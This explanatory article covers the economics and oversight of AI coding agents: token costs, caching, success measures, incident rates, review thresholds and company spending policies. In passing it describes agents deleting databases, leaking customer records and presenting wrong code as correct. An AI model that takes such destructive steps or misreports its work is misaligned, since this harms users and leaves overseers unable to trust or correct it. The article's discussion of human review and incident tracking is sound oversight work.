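# Operational metrics for AI coding agents: weighing token cost against success, and using incident rates to decide when people must review

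## How coding agents use tokens, and what counts as success, an incident and a review

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to search a code base, edit files, run commands and return a finished change. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Providers charge for the model by the token, a unit of text that Anthropic's *Pricing* puts at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. An organisation that deploys agents therefore has to work out whether the results justify the token bill. It also has to decide how closely people should check the agents' work, since an agent that can run commands can delete a database. One way to decide is to count the harmful or nearly harmful things the agents do, and make human review compulsory once the count or rate crosses a preset limit, called the review threshold.

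### The agent loop and its arithmetic

The software around the model, called the harness, runs the agent in a loop:

1. A developer types a request. The harness assembles the context, which is everything it sends to the model in one call: standing instructions, tool descriptions, the request, earlier steps and the contents of files.
2. The model reads the context and produces a short output, usually a tool call such as an instruction to open a file or run a test.
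3. The harness runs the tool and appends both the model's output and the tool's result to the context.
4. The harness sends the whole context to the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call in it.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent must resend the full history each time. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that even a very short question late in a long session incurs a charge for everything before it.

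Suppose the first call carries *c* tokens and each turn of the loop adds *g* more. Call number *k* then carries *c* + (*k* − 1)*g* tokens, and adding up *n* calls gives

total input = *n·c* + *g·n*(*n* − 1)/2

Suppose an agent runs for 40 turns, with a starting context of 10,000 tokens that grows by 2,000 a turn. Sending the starting context 40 times uses 400,000 input tokens, and resending the accumulated history uses another 1,560,000. The total is 1.96 million, even though the context never exceeds 88,000 tokens. The number of history tokens grows with the square of the number of turns, so a run of 80 turns needs 7.12 million input tokens, about 3.6 times as many.

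These numbers are close to what agents do in practice. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released records of 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex, collected mostly at the University of Washington. The context grew on nearly all steps, and on those steps it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes one bug fix that took Claude Code 50 model calls and 2.70 million tokens. Our rough two-parameter formula, with the same *c* and *g* as above, gives 2.95 million. The paper's modified agent fixed the same bug in 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens, where the formula gives 0.44 million.

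### What caching does to the bill

Almost all of that input repeats text from earlier calls. After each call, the provider stores the processed context for a while. If the next call begins with the same text, the provider bills the repeated part as cached input, at a much lower rate. OpenAI calculates the total charge by multiplying the number of input, cached input and output tokens by their respective rates and adding the results.

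In the 40-turn run only 88,000 input tokens are ever new: the opening 10,000 and 39 additions of 2,000. The other 1,872,000 are repeats. At illustrative prices per million tokens of $5 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output, and with 20,000 tokens of output over the whole run, the sums are:

- without caching: $9.80 for input + $0.50 for output = $10.30
- with caching: $0.44 for new input + $0.94 for cached input + $0.50 for output = $1.88

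This leaves out the fee some providers charge for writing to the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour, which would add 11 or 44 cents to this run.

Caching cuts the price by 82% here, but Sepidband and colleagues point out that it doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model processes. In their tests on one benchmark, Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 3.7 million tokens per issue, and 98% of those were cache reads. Ranking two runs by raw token count can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by dollar cost.

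The illustrative prices match Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 5, which is no longer its newest model. The table below applies more recent prices to the same 40 turns. The prices for Opus 5.5 come from Anthropic, those for Fable 5.2 from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, those for the two GPT models from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and those for Gemini from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Gemini's prices doubled on 1 December 2026, when a promotion ended.

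| Model | Input, per million | Cached input | Output | Run without caching | Run with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (Claude Opus 5) | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $10.30 | $1.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $8.24 | $1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $16.48 | $1.88 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $16.48 | $2.25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $4.12 | $0.56 |
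| Gemini 4 Carbon or Argon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $8.24 | $1.13 |

Fable 5.2's input price is 60% higher than Opus 5's, but the run costs the same on both because Fable 5.2 has a larger cache discount. Cached input costs a fortieth as much as fresh input on Fable 5.2, a tenth on Opus 5, and a twentieth on the other models in the table. The input price is therefore a poor guide to the total cost of a long agent run. The table also uses the same run for every model. In practice, one model may need 25 turns where another needs 60, and that difference can easily outweigh the difference in price.

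Two assumptions behind the $1.88 are questionable. The first is that the cache always works. According to Anthropic, caches expire after five minutes by default for customers who pay by the token and after an hour for subscribers. This hardly matters while the agent works alone, because calls follow one another within seconds, but the cache can expire when a person stops to read, think or have lunch. Zhu and colleagues found that cached tokens made up 97.5% of the input on calls that followed a tool result and 84.4% on calls that followed a message from the user. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on serving agents more efficiently, groups the same records by length of pause and finds that the average cached share of a call falls from 96% after a gap of under a minute to 17% after more than an hour. In the worked example, the input at turn 40 would cost 44 cents with a complete cache miss, compared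 with 5 cents with a hit.

The formula also assumes that the context only grows. When a session nears the model's limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary (compaction), and the context starts growing again from a smaller size. The formula therefore overstates the total for very long sessions. Zhu and colleagues saw compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and more often in Codex than in Claude Code. A developer can get much of the same saving by starting a new session between unrelated tasks. At the illustrative prices, with caching and with output proportional to the number of turns, two 40-turn runs together cost $3.75, while one 80-turn run costs $5.32.

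### What real sessions cost

The TraceLab group has since enlarged its collection. The newer snapshot on SyFI TraceLab, the project's public site, covers 52 users, 8,058 sessions and 114.2 billion input tokens, of which 109.2 billion were cached. A session here is one continuous conversation with the agent, and it may contain a single request or more than a hundred. At list prices of July 2026, SyFI TraceLab puts the cost of a session at:

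| | Cost per session |
|---|---|
| Median | $0.79 |
| Mean | $11.80 |
| 90th percentile | $14.30 |
| 99th percentile | $209 |

The mean is 15 times the median. Someone who used the median to budget for a thousand sessions would set aside $790 and spend close to $12,000. The percentiles imply that the most expensive 1% of sessions account for at least 17% of total spending. A few very long sessions can therefore determine whether a month's spending looks high or low, and a comparison of two tools or two teams over a few dozen sessions may mostly reflect which one happened to have a long session. Most of the spending is on input, most of which is cached.

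This sample is mainly researchers who build computer systems, and the dollar figures are list-price equivalents, which may differ from what anyone paid. Anthropic gives an average across enterprise deployments of about $13 per developer per active day, with 90% of users below $30. In 2025 the same guidance, then titled *Manage costs effectively*, gave $6 a day with 90% below $12, so the average has roughly doubled. Neither figure is linked to what the developers got done.

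### Three measures of success

An organisation has to define what counts as a result before it can judge its token bill against results. Three definitions are common, and they measure different things.

**Tests pass.** The agent's change makes a fixed set of automated tests succeed, often ones the agent could not see while it worked. Most benchmarks use this measure, including those in the FlowPlan experiments. It is repeatable, and a computer can apply it thousands of times at little cost, but it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

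**The change merges.** The agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code, and the team accepts it. Company dashboards tend to use this kind of measure. For example, Anthropic offers its business customers counts of the lines of code that developers accepted and of the pull requests they shipped with Claude Code's help. Merging reflects human judgement about whether the change was wanted and whether others can maintain it. It also depends on how strict the reviewers are, so a team's merge rate will rise if it stops reading carefully.

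**The change survives in use.** The code is still in place and doing its job after a stated period. This measure is the closest to what the organisation is paying for, but it takes the longest to collect. Somebody has to choose the period, such as 30 days, and decide whether to count large rewrites as failures or only reversals. Changes newer than that period have to be left out, or a team that ships a lot of new code will look better than it is. Survival can also mislead, because code that nobody runs can stay in place, and teams sometimes remove good code because the product changed direction.

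A change can pass its tests and still fail in use. Imagine an online shop whose payment requests sometimes time out. A developer asks an agent to make the shop retry after a timeout. The tests simulate a timeout in which the bank never received the request, so the retry goes through and every test passes. A colleague reads the change, finds it tidy and merges it. In live use, some timeouts happen after the bank has taken the money, and the retry charges the customer a second time. Eleven days later, an engineer traces customers' complaints to the change and reverses it.

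This counts as a success on a benchmark and on a dashboard of merged pull requests, but as a failure when success is measured by survival, and the organisation pays for refunds and an engineer's time on top of the tokens. A badly written test can also reject a change that a team would gladly have merged and kept. Cost per success is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded, so the figure is close to meaningless without the organisation's definition of success.

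### Incidents, near misses and rates

The double charges also count as an incident. An incident is an agent action or agent-made change that caused harm, or would have caused harm if nothing had stopped it. The second kind is called a near miss. The change that led to the double charges would have been a near miss if a reviewer had noticed the flaw before the merge.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than harm and show where an agent is dangerous before it does damage. They are also hard to count. Taken literally, the definition covers every serious bug that a reviewer catches, which could mean several a week on a busy team. Someone has to judge what would have happened, and an oversensitive automated check will add harmless commands to the count when it blocks them. Better detection also raises the count, even while it makes the agents safer. A total that combines harm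 and near misses is therefore hard to interpret, and a safety team does better to report them separately.

Severity is a grade for how much harm an incident did, or could have done, and how hard that harm is to undo. If an agent wipes a developer's working folder, everything in it is lost, but restoring it takes only a minute if the server has a copy. An agent that emails one customer's records to another may expose very little data, but nobody can take it back. A near miss is graded by the harm it would probably have done.

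An incident rate divides the number of incidents by some measure of activity, and the choice of measure greatly affects the result. Suppose, for illustration, that four incidents had occurred in the 8,058 sessions and 743,819 tool calls that TraceLab recorded. That would be about one incident per 2,000 sessions, or one per 186,000 tool calls. The second rate sounds far more reassuring, though both describe the same four events. Many tool calls only read files, and these harmless calls lower the rate per call. A rate per session rises if agents move on to longer tasks, because each session then contains more chances to go wrong, even if each action is as safe as before. A rate per merged change would suit the payment bug, but it would miss anything an agent broke while working on a change that never merged.

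### Approving an action and reviewing a merge

People use "human review" for two separate checks. In action approval, a person or software allows or refuses a single agent action, such as a shell command, before it runs. In merge review, a person reads a finished code change before it enters the shared code.

Action approval can prevent immediate damage, such as the deletion of a live database, but it requires too many decisions. Sessions in the original TraceLab data averaged 101 tool calls, and a developer who had to approve each of them would soon be clicking "yes" by reflex. In practice, most calls go through without anyone looking. Zhu and colleagues timed about 253,000 Codex tool calls and compared each call's total duration with the time the tool itself ran. The difference, which would include any wait for permission, was 0.24 seconds or less for nine calls in ten, too little time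 for anyone to read the command. Approvers also see each command with little context. A command that runs a script looks the same whatever the script contains, and a series of individually sensible edits can add up to a bad design.

A merge reviewer sees the whole change and can judge whether it is a good idea. But the review comes after the agent has finished, and it covers only the code. If the agent deleted a table or leaked a password while it worked, the review is too late to prevent it, and the proposed change may not show it. Reviewers also tire, skim long changes and miss faults that appear only with live data.

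In the payment example, action approval would not have helped, because the agent only edited a file and ran some tests. Merge review was the only human check that could have caught the problem, and it failed. Merge review would not have prevented a database deletion, because even a careful reviewer would have found nothing to object to. A threshold that requires "human review" after a certain number of incidents, without specifying which kind, may therefore add hours of checking at a point where those incidents could not have been caught.

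## Spend more, spend less, or measure the result: three views of the token bill

Companies disagree about how many tokens their engineers should use. Some have set minimum spending targets, some have set caps, and others hold that the bill is meaningful only when divided by what the engineers produced. Few large companies have kept the same policy. Meta, Salesforce and Uber all encouraged heavy use early in 2026 but were working to control the cost by the end of the summer.

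### The case for heavy use

The case for spending more is that a software engineer at a large American company can cost $300,000 a year or more, so tokens that save even a modest part of that person's time are worth buying. In a March 2026 keynote reported by Fortune (2026), Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, imagined giving every engineer tokens worth about half of base pay, on top of that pay, "so that they could be amplified 10 times". 3DTested's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia engineers should use AI tokens* covers a podcast from the same conference, on which Huang expressed alarm at the idea of a $500,000 engineer who used less than $250,000 of tokens a year. When one of the hosts asked whether Nvidia was spending around $2 billion a year on tokens for its engineers, Huang answered, "We're trying to."

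Huang has a financial interest in this argument because Nvidia gains when people use more tokens, but people who pay for the tokens make the same case. For *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely asked people at 15 companies in April 2026 how they were handling the rising cost. The founder of a 700-person infrastructure company estimated token spending at perhaps $2,000 a month per employee and asked, "Who cares, then, when engineers already cost $200-400K/year in cash comp?" Even $5,000 a month didn't seem outrageous to this founder. A manager at a healthcare company, where one engineer had spent $1,400 in a day, said "we WANT devs to spend more on tokens!" The company's traffic was growing more than tenfold a year, and the same team was keeping its systems running. An e-commerce company banned any model weaker than Claude Opus 4.7 for coding, reasoning that a small error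 in live code creates hours of work.

Nobody knows in advance which uses of agents will be worth the money, so a company that cuts spending early may cut the experiments it needs to find out. A principal engineer at a 50-person start-up expected to raise the budget first and optimise later, fearing that the company would otherwise "kill AI usage momentum". About half of Gergely's respondents took roughly this position, which the newsletter sums up as "let it rip and start measuring".

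Salesforce expected its engineers to spend at least $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. One of them described the policy for the previous week's issue of *The Pulse*, in which Gergely looked at spending targets. A widget on each engineer's Mac showed their spending next to these minimums. There was also a maximum, but engineers could exceed it by pressing a button, and some departments had just removed it.

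The floor comes to $2,040 a year, less than a hundredth of what Jensen Huang had in mind, so "spend more" covers some very different policies. Pike (2026) reports in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* that the software company StrongDM argued in February for spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day. Pike runs a start-up that reached about that level and then cut back.

### Tokenmaxxing

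If a company ranks employees by how many tokens they use, or flags those who use too few, employees can use more tokens without doing more useful work. Raising token use for its own sake is called tokenmaxxing, and the best-known case is at Meta.

In April 2026 The Information reported, in a passage Gergely quotes, that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics. It tracked the usage of more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's employees had used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days.

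Gergely prices those tokens at $900 million at Anthropic's list rates, but guesses that the real bill was $100 million or more. The list-price figure is about $15 per million tokens, which looks too high for agents that mostly reread cached context. The sessions on SyFI TraceLab cost about 83 cents per million input tokens, and at that rate Meta's usage for the month would have cost $50 million. The true cost depends on the models and on how much of the input was cached, so token counts would be a poor basis for a ranking even if nobody cheated.

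Some people did cheat. Microsoft had run its own leaderboard since January, and an engineer there told Gergely three ways to inflate the numbers: asking the agent questions the documentation already answers, having it prototype features nobody intends to build, and giving it jobs that would go faster by hand. The engineer was new to the company and only wanted to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". At Salesforce, engineers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. Engineers at Meta said that careless AI-generated code had also contributed to some outages, so the harm there may have gone beyond the token bill.

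These accounts come from a handful of anonymous engineers and don't show how much of any company's usage was padding. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) spoke to more than 50 customers for the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *TokenBudgeting*, they concluded that the Meta and Uber stories stemmed from poor incentives they had not found at other organisations.

Meta's leaderboard came down two days after the news broke. Gergely wrote that Meta had abolished it, but Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee had taken it down without the company asking. The State of AI, citing The Information, reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, warned employees in a memo that month against using AI without a real purpose.

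A second memo followed in June. Mann's *Tokenminimizing* (2026), the original report in The Information, says it came just weeks after Meta had pushed staff to adopt the tools. The memo announced token limits, automatic alerts for unusual spikes, and a platform to track usage and spending in real time, according to the summary in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026).

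Other companies also gave up their rankings. Amazon scrapped its leaderboard in May to stop workers chasing scores, according to a Financial Times headline that Generative AI for Curious People cites. Shopify renamed the leaderboard it had built in 2025 a "usage dashboard" and added circuit breakers that cut off a person's access when their spending jumps within a day. The breakers have caught runaway agents and faults in Shopify's own infrastructure.

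### The case for a limit

Uber is the usual example of AI spending without limits. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information in April that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". The Information reported only that the full-year AI budget had run out a few months into 2026. The four-month figure appears in later coverage, including *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026), which describes the budget as the one for AI coding tools.

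An overrun means the forecast was wrong, but not necessarily that Uber wasted the money. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, had a more serious complaint that nobody could connect the usage to useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said in May. According to the engineering institution IET, he also said Uber would have to start trading token costs against headcount.

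By June, Uber was limiting each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool, a company spokesperson said in Bloomberg Law's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) calculated that an engineer with two tools could still spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's American engineers. The cap allowed about $70 per working day on each tool, compared with Anthropic's average of $13 across enterprises, so it restricted only the heaviest users.

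Limits became more pressing as suppliers moved to charging by the token. GitHub's Copilot used to charge by the request, and GitHub acknowledged that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same. GitHub had absorbed much of the difference and called this "no longer sustainable". *Updates to GitHub Copilot billing and plans* (GitHub, 2026) confirms that metered billing began on 1 June. A business seat still costs $19 a month but now includes $19 of credits, spent at each model's published token rates. That would pay for about ten 40-turn runs at $1.88 each. A company can pool its employees' credits, set a budget for each user, and decide whether work stops or charges continue when the pool is empty. Anthropic has made a similar change, and The Information reports that many Anthropic customers now struggle to predict their costs.

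The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) forecast on 24 June that AI coding costs would exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. Gartner assumes that light users will become regular ones, that vendors will keep moving to metered prices, and that model prices will rise as AI companies try to become profitable. It also says that the coding tools do little to keep costs down.

The press release gives no salary and no starting cost, so readers can't check the calculation. Anthropic's average of $13 per active day comes to about $3,100 over 240 working days. To match a salary of, say, $100,000, that would have to rise about 32-fold by 2028. That is five doublings, and the last one took about a year. Some developers already spend that much. One fintech engineer told Gergely of colleagues spending $500 a day, which would be $120,000 a year. But they are far from average. Huang and colleagues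 cite data from customers of the finance company Ramp showing that the median company spends $136 a year per employee on AI and the company at the 99th percentile spends almost $90,000. For Gartner's forecast to come true, the average developer's spending would have to reach today's extreme within two years or so, which seems unlikely.

The predicted direction is easier to believe than the predicted date. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, cites a brief in which the consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. Using 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price makes the bill 2.75 times as large.

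### How caps and routing work

Databricks, a data-software company, began with a single monthly limit for each engineer. Agrawal, Cao and colleagues, in *How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend*, say that between 500 and 1,000 engineers hit it every month and had to file a request. One number could not do both of the jobs that the company wanted from it. A limit low enough to stop a runaway program kept interrupting ordinary work, and a limit high enough to leave ordinary work alone let an accident consume a month's money in an afternoon. Databricks now lets an engineer spend up to the lower of two amounts:

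- what the engineer has spent so far this month, plus a fixed increment
- the engineer's monthly maximum

Suppose the increment is $100 and the maximum is $1,000. An engineer who has spent $300 at the start of the day can go up to $400. As they get close, they are asked on Slack to confirm that the spending is intentional, and one click raises the ceiling to $500 without anyone's approval. To go past $1,000, the engineer has to ask a manager, who can grant a higher tier for the length of a project, typically one, three or six months.

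A script that loops overnight should therefore stop after $100, since, as the company puts it, "An unattended cron job cannot click a Slack button." However, Databricks also runs a daily job that automatically raises people's ceilings when they come close, so a runaway script might spend two increments before it stops. The company sells the software that enforces these limits, and most of what it reports about the new scheme is its expectation that very few people will hit the daily limit. It also says it never meant to reduce AI usage, and this kind of cap is compatible with the case for heavy use.

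Routing means sending each piece of work to the cheapest model that can do it. The simplest way is to change the default model. One software company told Gergely that this alone cut its costs by 30%. Salesforce, which had set minimum spending targets in the spring, says better defaults saved it $864,000 in their first week. Databricks' *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* (2026) describes another way: developers who reach a spending limit are switched to a cheaper model instead of losing access.

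Routing is difficult because nobody knows how hard a task is until somebody has started it. Pike compares it to choosing easy jobs for a junior developer and finding that one of them is extremely hard. A cheaper, weaker model may give up after using few tokens, or it may work for a long time and present wrong code as correct. The saving therefore depends on how often the cheaper model fails and what each failure costs, which a comparison of token prices leaves out.

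Most of the companies Huang and colleagues interviewed had a hard spending cap, but the amounts varied. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month, while Stripe and Workday allowed about $2,000. People work around caps as they do around targets. Some employees draft ideas in Microsoft's unmetered Copilot chat before using Claude or Codex. That is probably harmless, but it means a company's metered bill can fall while its employees use just as much AI.

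### The case for measuring the result

People who hold the third view think companies should measure results rather than argue about how much to spend. LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing is the new lines of code* compares token counts to the old habit of judging programmers by how many lines they wrote, which anyone could inflate with filler. A productivity lead at a 2,000-person software company told Gergely, "More spend should mean better outcomes. If not, we are doing something wrong." One large American airline already budgets this way, according to Huang and colleagues. It sets aside a share of each project's expected revenue for expenses, which must cover tokens as well as travel and contractors.

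A break-even calculation restates the dispute over high and low spending in terms of output. The table shows how much more an engineer would have to produce to cover the cost of the tokens, assuming the engineer costs $300,000 and works 240 days a year.

| Level of spending | Tokens per year | Extra output needed |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's minimum | $2,040 | 0.7% |
| Anthropic's enterprise average | $3,120 | 1% |
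| Uber's June cap, with two tools | $36,000 | 12% |
| The infrastructure founder's $5,000 a month | $60,000 | 20% |
| Jensen Huang's half of pay | $150,000 | 50% |
| StrongDM's $1,000 a day | $240,000 | 80% |

This calculation leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing the extra code. Even so, the spending at the bottom of the table is justified only by evidence of a very large gain. At the top, almost any real gain is enough, and an elaborate system for saving tokens could cost more than it saves.

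Uber has moved towards this view since its overrun. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, reports that weekly requests to agents grew 9.4-fold between February and August. Total spending has been fairly stable only since April, so part of that growth came before it levelled off. With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests was 34% lower in July than at its peak. Uber has also replaced separate budgets for each tool with one shared allowance, with warnings at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending. Cost per request doesn't measure results, and for its automated agents Uber tracks the cost per merged pull request, per review and per alert, alongside a measure of quality such as how often engineers reverse the changes.

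A low average cost can also include wasteful spending. Pike's start-up was spending $10,000 a week on agents while Pike's co-founder was shipping 30 pull requests in a day. At that rate over a five-day week, each pull request would have cost about $67. Within a couple of days, the founders cut the spending sharply and kept most of their speed, so the last few thousand dollars a week had added very little. A company can use cost per result to judge whether agents are worth having at all, but to set a budget it needs to know how much more it would get by spending more. Usually the only way to find out is to change the budget and see how the results change.

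### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about individual tasks. The e-commerce company that banned weaker models believes that a more expensive attempt is more likely to be right. A finance company's head of AI told Gergely that Opus was only a few per cent better than the cheaper Sonnet and used up budgets almost immediately. Salesforce goes further, saying that too much context makes an agent's answers worse by distracting the model from what matters. These claims can all be true, because paying for a stronger model is different from paying for longer reasoning or for rereading irrelevant files.

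Even if extra tokens solve more tasks, the organisation may not ship more, because work can pile up elsewhere. At the fintech company where some developers spent $500 a day, code now waits for human reviewers, and at the healthcare company, engineers wait for the product and design teams. Salesforce reports that merged pull requests per developer rose 88.1% in the year to July, and that its own machine-learning score of output rose 200.3%. But the company changed a lot else that year and gives no comparison group, and Macdonald could not find similar gains at Uber. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, has also studied whether bigger token budgets bring more software.

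The third view has its own difficulty, because some useful work leaves no trace in the code. Part of the healthcare company's gain is that it did not have to hire more people. OpenAI, in a post that Pike quotes, says that a failed attempt by an agent is "still useful information" and costs the company almost nothing. Pike replies that this is easy to say when your tokens are free. An engineer who has an agent build three designs and rejects two of them may be saving the company from a bad decision. But the rejected designs look the same in the records as the features that the Microsoft engineer prototyped and threw away, because both used a lot of tokens and produced no merged code.

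## How to calculate what a successful task costs

Cost per success spreads the cost of an agent's failed attempts over its successful ones. The basic formula is simple, but the result depends heavily on what the company counts as a cost and what it does after a failure.

In a hypothetical example, agent A costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while agent B costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. We first assume that an automated test shows immediately and for free whether an attempt has worked, and that the company retries each task until an attempt succeeds.

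### Dividing cost by the chance of success

Let *C* be the average cost of an attempt and *p* the chance that it succeeds. The company always pays for a first attempt. It pays for a second only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − *p*, and for a third only if the first two both fail. If every attempt has the same chance regardless of what happened before, the expected cost is

*C* + *C*(1 − *p*) + *C*(1 − *p*)² + … = *C*/*p*

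Agent A needs two attempts on average at $0.40 each, so a success costs $0.80. Agent B needs 1.25 attempts on average at $1.00 each, so a success costs $1.25. Agent A is cheaper per success even though it fails two and a half times as often.

A limit on retries doesn't change this figure, because it reduces spending and successes in the same proportion. If the company gives up after three tries, A makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 attempts per task on average, which costs $0.70, and it solves 87.5% of the tasks. That is still $0.80 per success. Solovey (2026) derives the same formula in *Cost Per Task, Not Cost Per Token* but says that a limit makes each solved task more expensive, which is wrong under the formula's assumptions.

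Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, has published results that fit the formula. The model GLM 5.3 Flash attempted each of 21 coding tasks three times. Of the 63 attempts, 52 (83%) passed hidden checks. All 63 together cost $3.31, or 6.4 cents per success. Grok 4.6 also passed 83% but cost 15 times as much, or about 95 cents per success.

### When a failure costs more than a success

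An agent that is stuck may go on trying things for a long time, so failed attempts can cost more than successful ones. Call the two costs *c*<sub>f</sub> and *c*<sub>s</sub>. For every success there are (1 − *p*)/*p* failures on average, so

cost per success = *c*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>f</sub>(1 − *p*)/*p*

Agent A fails once for every success, and agent B fails once for every four. Suppose A's successful runs cost $0.30 each and its failed runs cost $0.50. Each success then costs $0.30 + $0.50 = $0.80, the same as before, because the earlier $0.40 was already the average of successful and failed runs. Averaging only the successful runs would give a *C* of $0.30 and a cost per success of $0.60, which is too low.

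The longer formula is useful when a company can reduce the cost of failed runs. If the harness could detect which of A's runs were going to fail and stop them at $0.20, A's cost per success would fall from $0.80 to $0.50, even with the same success rate. The same saving per failed run would reduce B's cost per success much less, because B rarely fails.

The cost has to cover the whole attempt. Kristensen and Klicius (2026) warn in *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* that shorter outputs can make a complete task more expensive. If a shortened output leaves out something the agent needs, the agent has to make another call, and each call resends the context.

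### Adding people's time

In practice, a person often has to find out whether an attempt worked. Suppose that takes $15 of someone's time, which is just under six minutes for an engineer who costs $300,000 a year. Solovey cites a study in which senior engineers took 4.3 minutes on average to review an AI-generated suggestion, so $15 is a plausible amount. If *h* is the cost of checking one attempt, the cost per success becomes (*C* + *h*)/*p*:

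- agent A: ($0.40 + $15) / 0.5 = $30.80
- agent B: ($1.00 + $15) / 0.8 = $20.00

The ranking has reversed, and token costs now hardly matter. A is cheaper per attempt, but someone has to read two of its attempts to get one good one. The two agents cost the same per success when a check costs 60 cents, or about 14 seconds of that engineer's time.

This assumes that the person reads every attempt. If automated tests reject all the failures first, the person reads only the successful attempt, whichever agent produced it. A then costs $0.80 + $15 = $15.80 and B costs $1.25 + $15 = $16.25, so A is slightly cheaper again. But if the tests let through more than 4% of the failed attempts, the extra reading makes A more expensive. A company with good tests can therefore use a weaker agent than a company that relies on its engineers to spot mistakes.

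### Changes that fail after acceptance

Reviewers miss faults too, as in the earlier example of the online shop whose payment retries charged customers twice. If a share *q* of accepted changes later fail, at an average loss of *L*, then

cost per accepted change = (*C* + *h*)/*p* + *qL*

Suppose 4% of A's accepted changes fail later and 1% of B's do, and each failure costs $500 in repairs and refunds. That adds an average of $20 to the cost of each accepted change from A and $5 to each from B, for totals of $50.80 and $25.00. A company that counts only surviving changes as successes should also divide these totals by 1 − *q*, the share of accepted changes that survive, which gives $52.92 and $25.25.

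Solovey, chief executive of the cloud-cost company DoiT, applies a similar formula to customer-service agents for an airline. In a consultancy's test, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 64% of the tasks and broke the airline's policy four times per 100 tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 58% and broke it nine times. Solovey assumes costs of $0.30 and $0.22 per attempt. On tokens alone, GPT-5.5 is cheaper, at 38 cents per success against 47. If each violation costs $25 to put right, Opus 4.8 is cheaper, at $1.47 against $2.63. The $25 is also an assumption, but Opus 4.8 comes out ahead whenever a violation costs more than about $1.80.

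The loss term is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Solovey suggests having a person grade a sample of the tasks that passed the automated checks to estimate *q*. The size of the loss is harder to estimate than *q* because a few rare disasters can account for most of it. If one change in a thousand causes a $100,000 outage, that adds $100 to the expected cost of every change, and a sample of a few hundred changes may well not include such an outage.

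### When retrying gains nothing

The formula *C*/*p* assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. This is often false, because some tasks are beyond the agent's ability.

If agent A always solves half of the company's tasks and never solves the other half, its success rate is still 50%. On ten tasks, the first round of attempts costs $4 and solves five, so each success costs $0.80. The company then spends another $2 retrying the other five and solves none, which raises the cost per success to $1.20. Each further round adds another $0.40.

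The estimate is also far too low when the split is less extreme. If A has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, its average success rate is again 50%. Retrying until success costs $0.44 on an easy task and $4.00 on a hard one. The average cost is $2.22, nearly three times *C*/*p*.

The airline test suggests that real tasks are unequal in this way. Each task was run eight times. If Opus 4.8 had the same 64% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on about 3% of them, but it did so on 34%. For GPT-5.5, the figures are about 1% expected and 22% observed. Some tasks must have been much easier than others for each model. Solovey fairly presents these results as evidence of Claude's reliability, but they also undermine the same article's assumption that retries are independent. The test covered customer service, but coding tasks surely vary in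 difficulty too.

A company can check this in its own records by calculating the success rates of first and second attempts separately. In the 90–10 example, the first attempt succeeds 50% of the time and the second only 18%, because most of the remaining tasks are hard. That is a good reason to pass tasks that fail the first attempt to a stronger agent or a person.

### The cost–success frontier

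If retries were independent and tests were free and perfect, the agent with the lowest *C*/*p* would always be the right choice, and nobody would need agent B. Three tries with A would solve 87.5% of tasks for $0.70, while one try with B would solve 80% for $1.00.

When retrying doesn't help, the company has to choose between solving 50 of 100 tasks for $40 with A and solving 80 for $100 with B. B's extra 30 successes cost $60, or $2 each. B is the better choice if a solved task is worth more than $2, even though A costs less per success. If an engineer has to do the tasks the agent fails, each solved task saves the cost of the engineer's work. If that work costs $100 a task, the average total cost is $50.40 per task with A and $21.00 with B.

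The ratio *C*/*p* cannot settle this choice because it leaves out what a success is worth. Plotting every agent's success rate against its cost is more informative. The cost–success frontier (also called the Pareto frontier) consists of the agents that no other agent beats on one measure without being worse on the other. A and B are both on it. An agent that cost $1.10 and solved 75% of tasks would not be, since B is cheaper and solves more. A company can ignore agents off the frontier but has to put a value on a solved task to choose between those on it.

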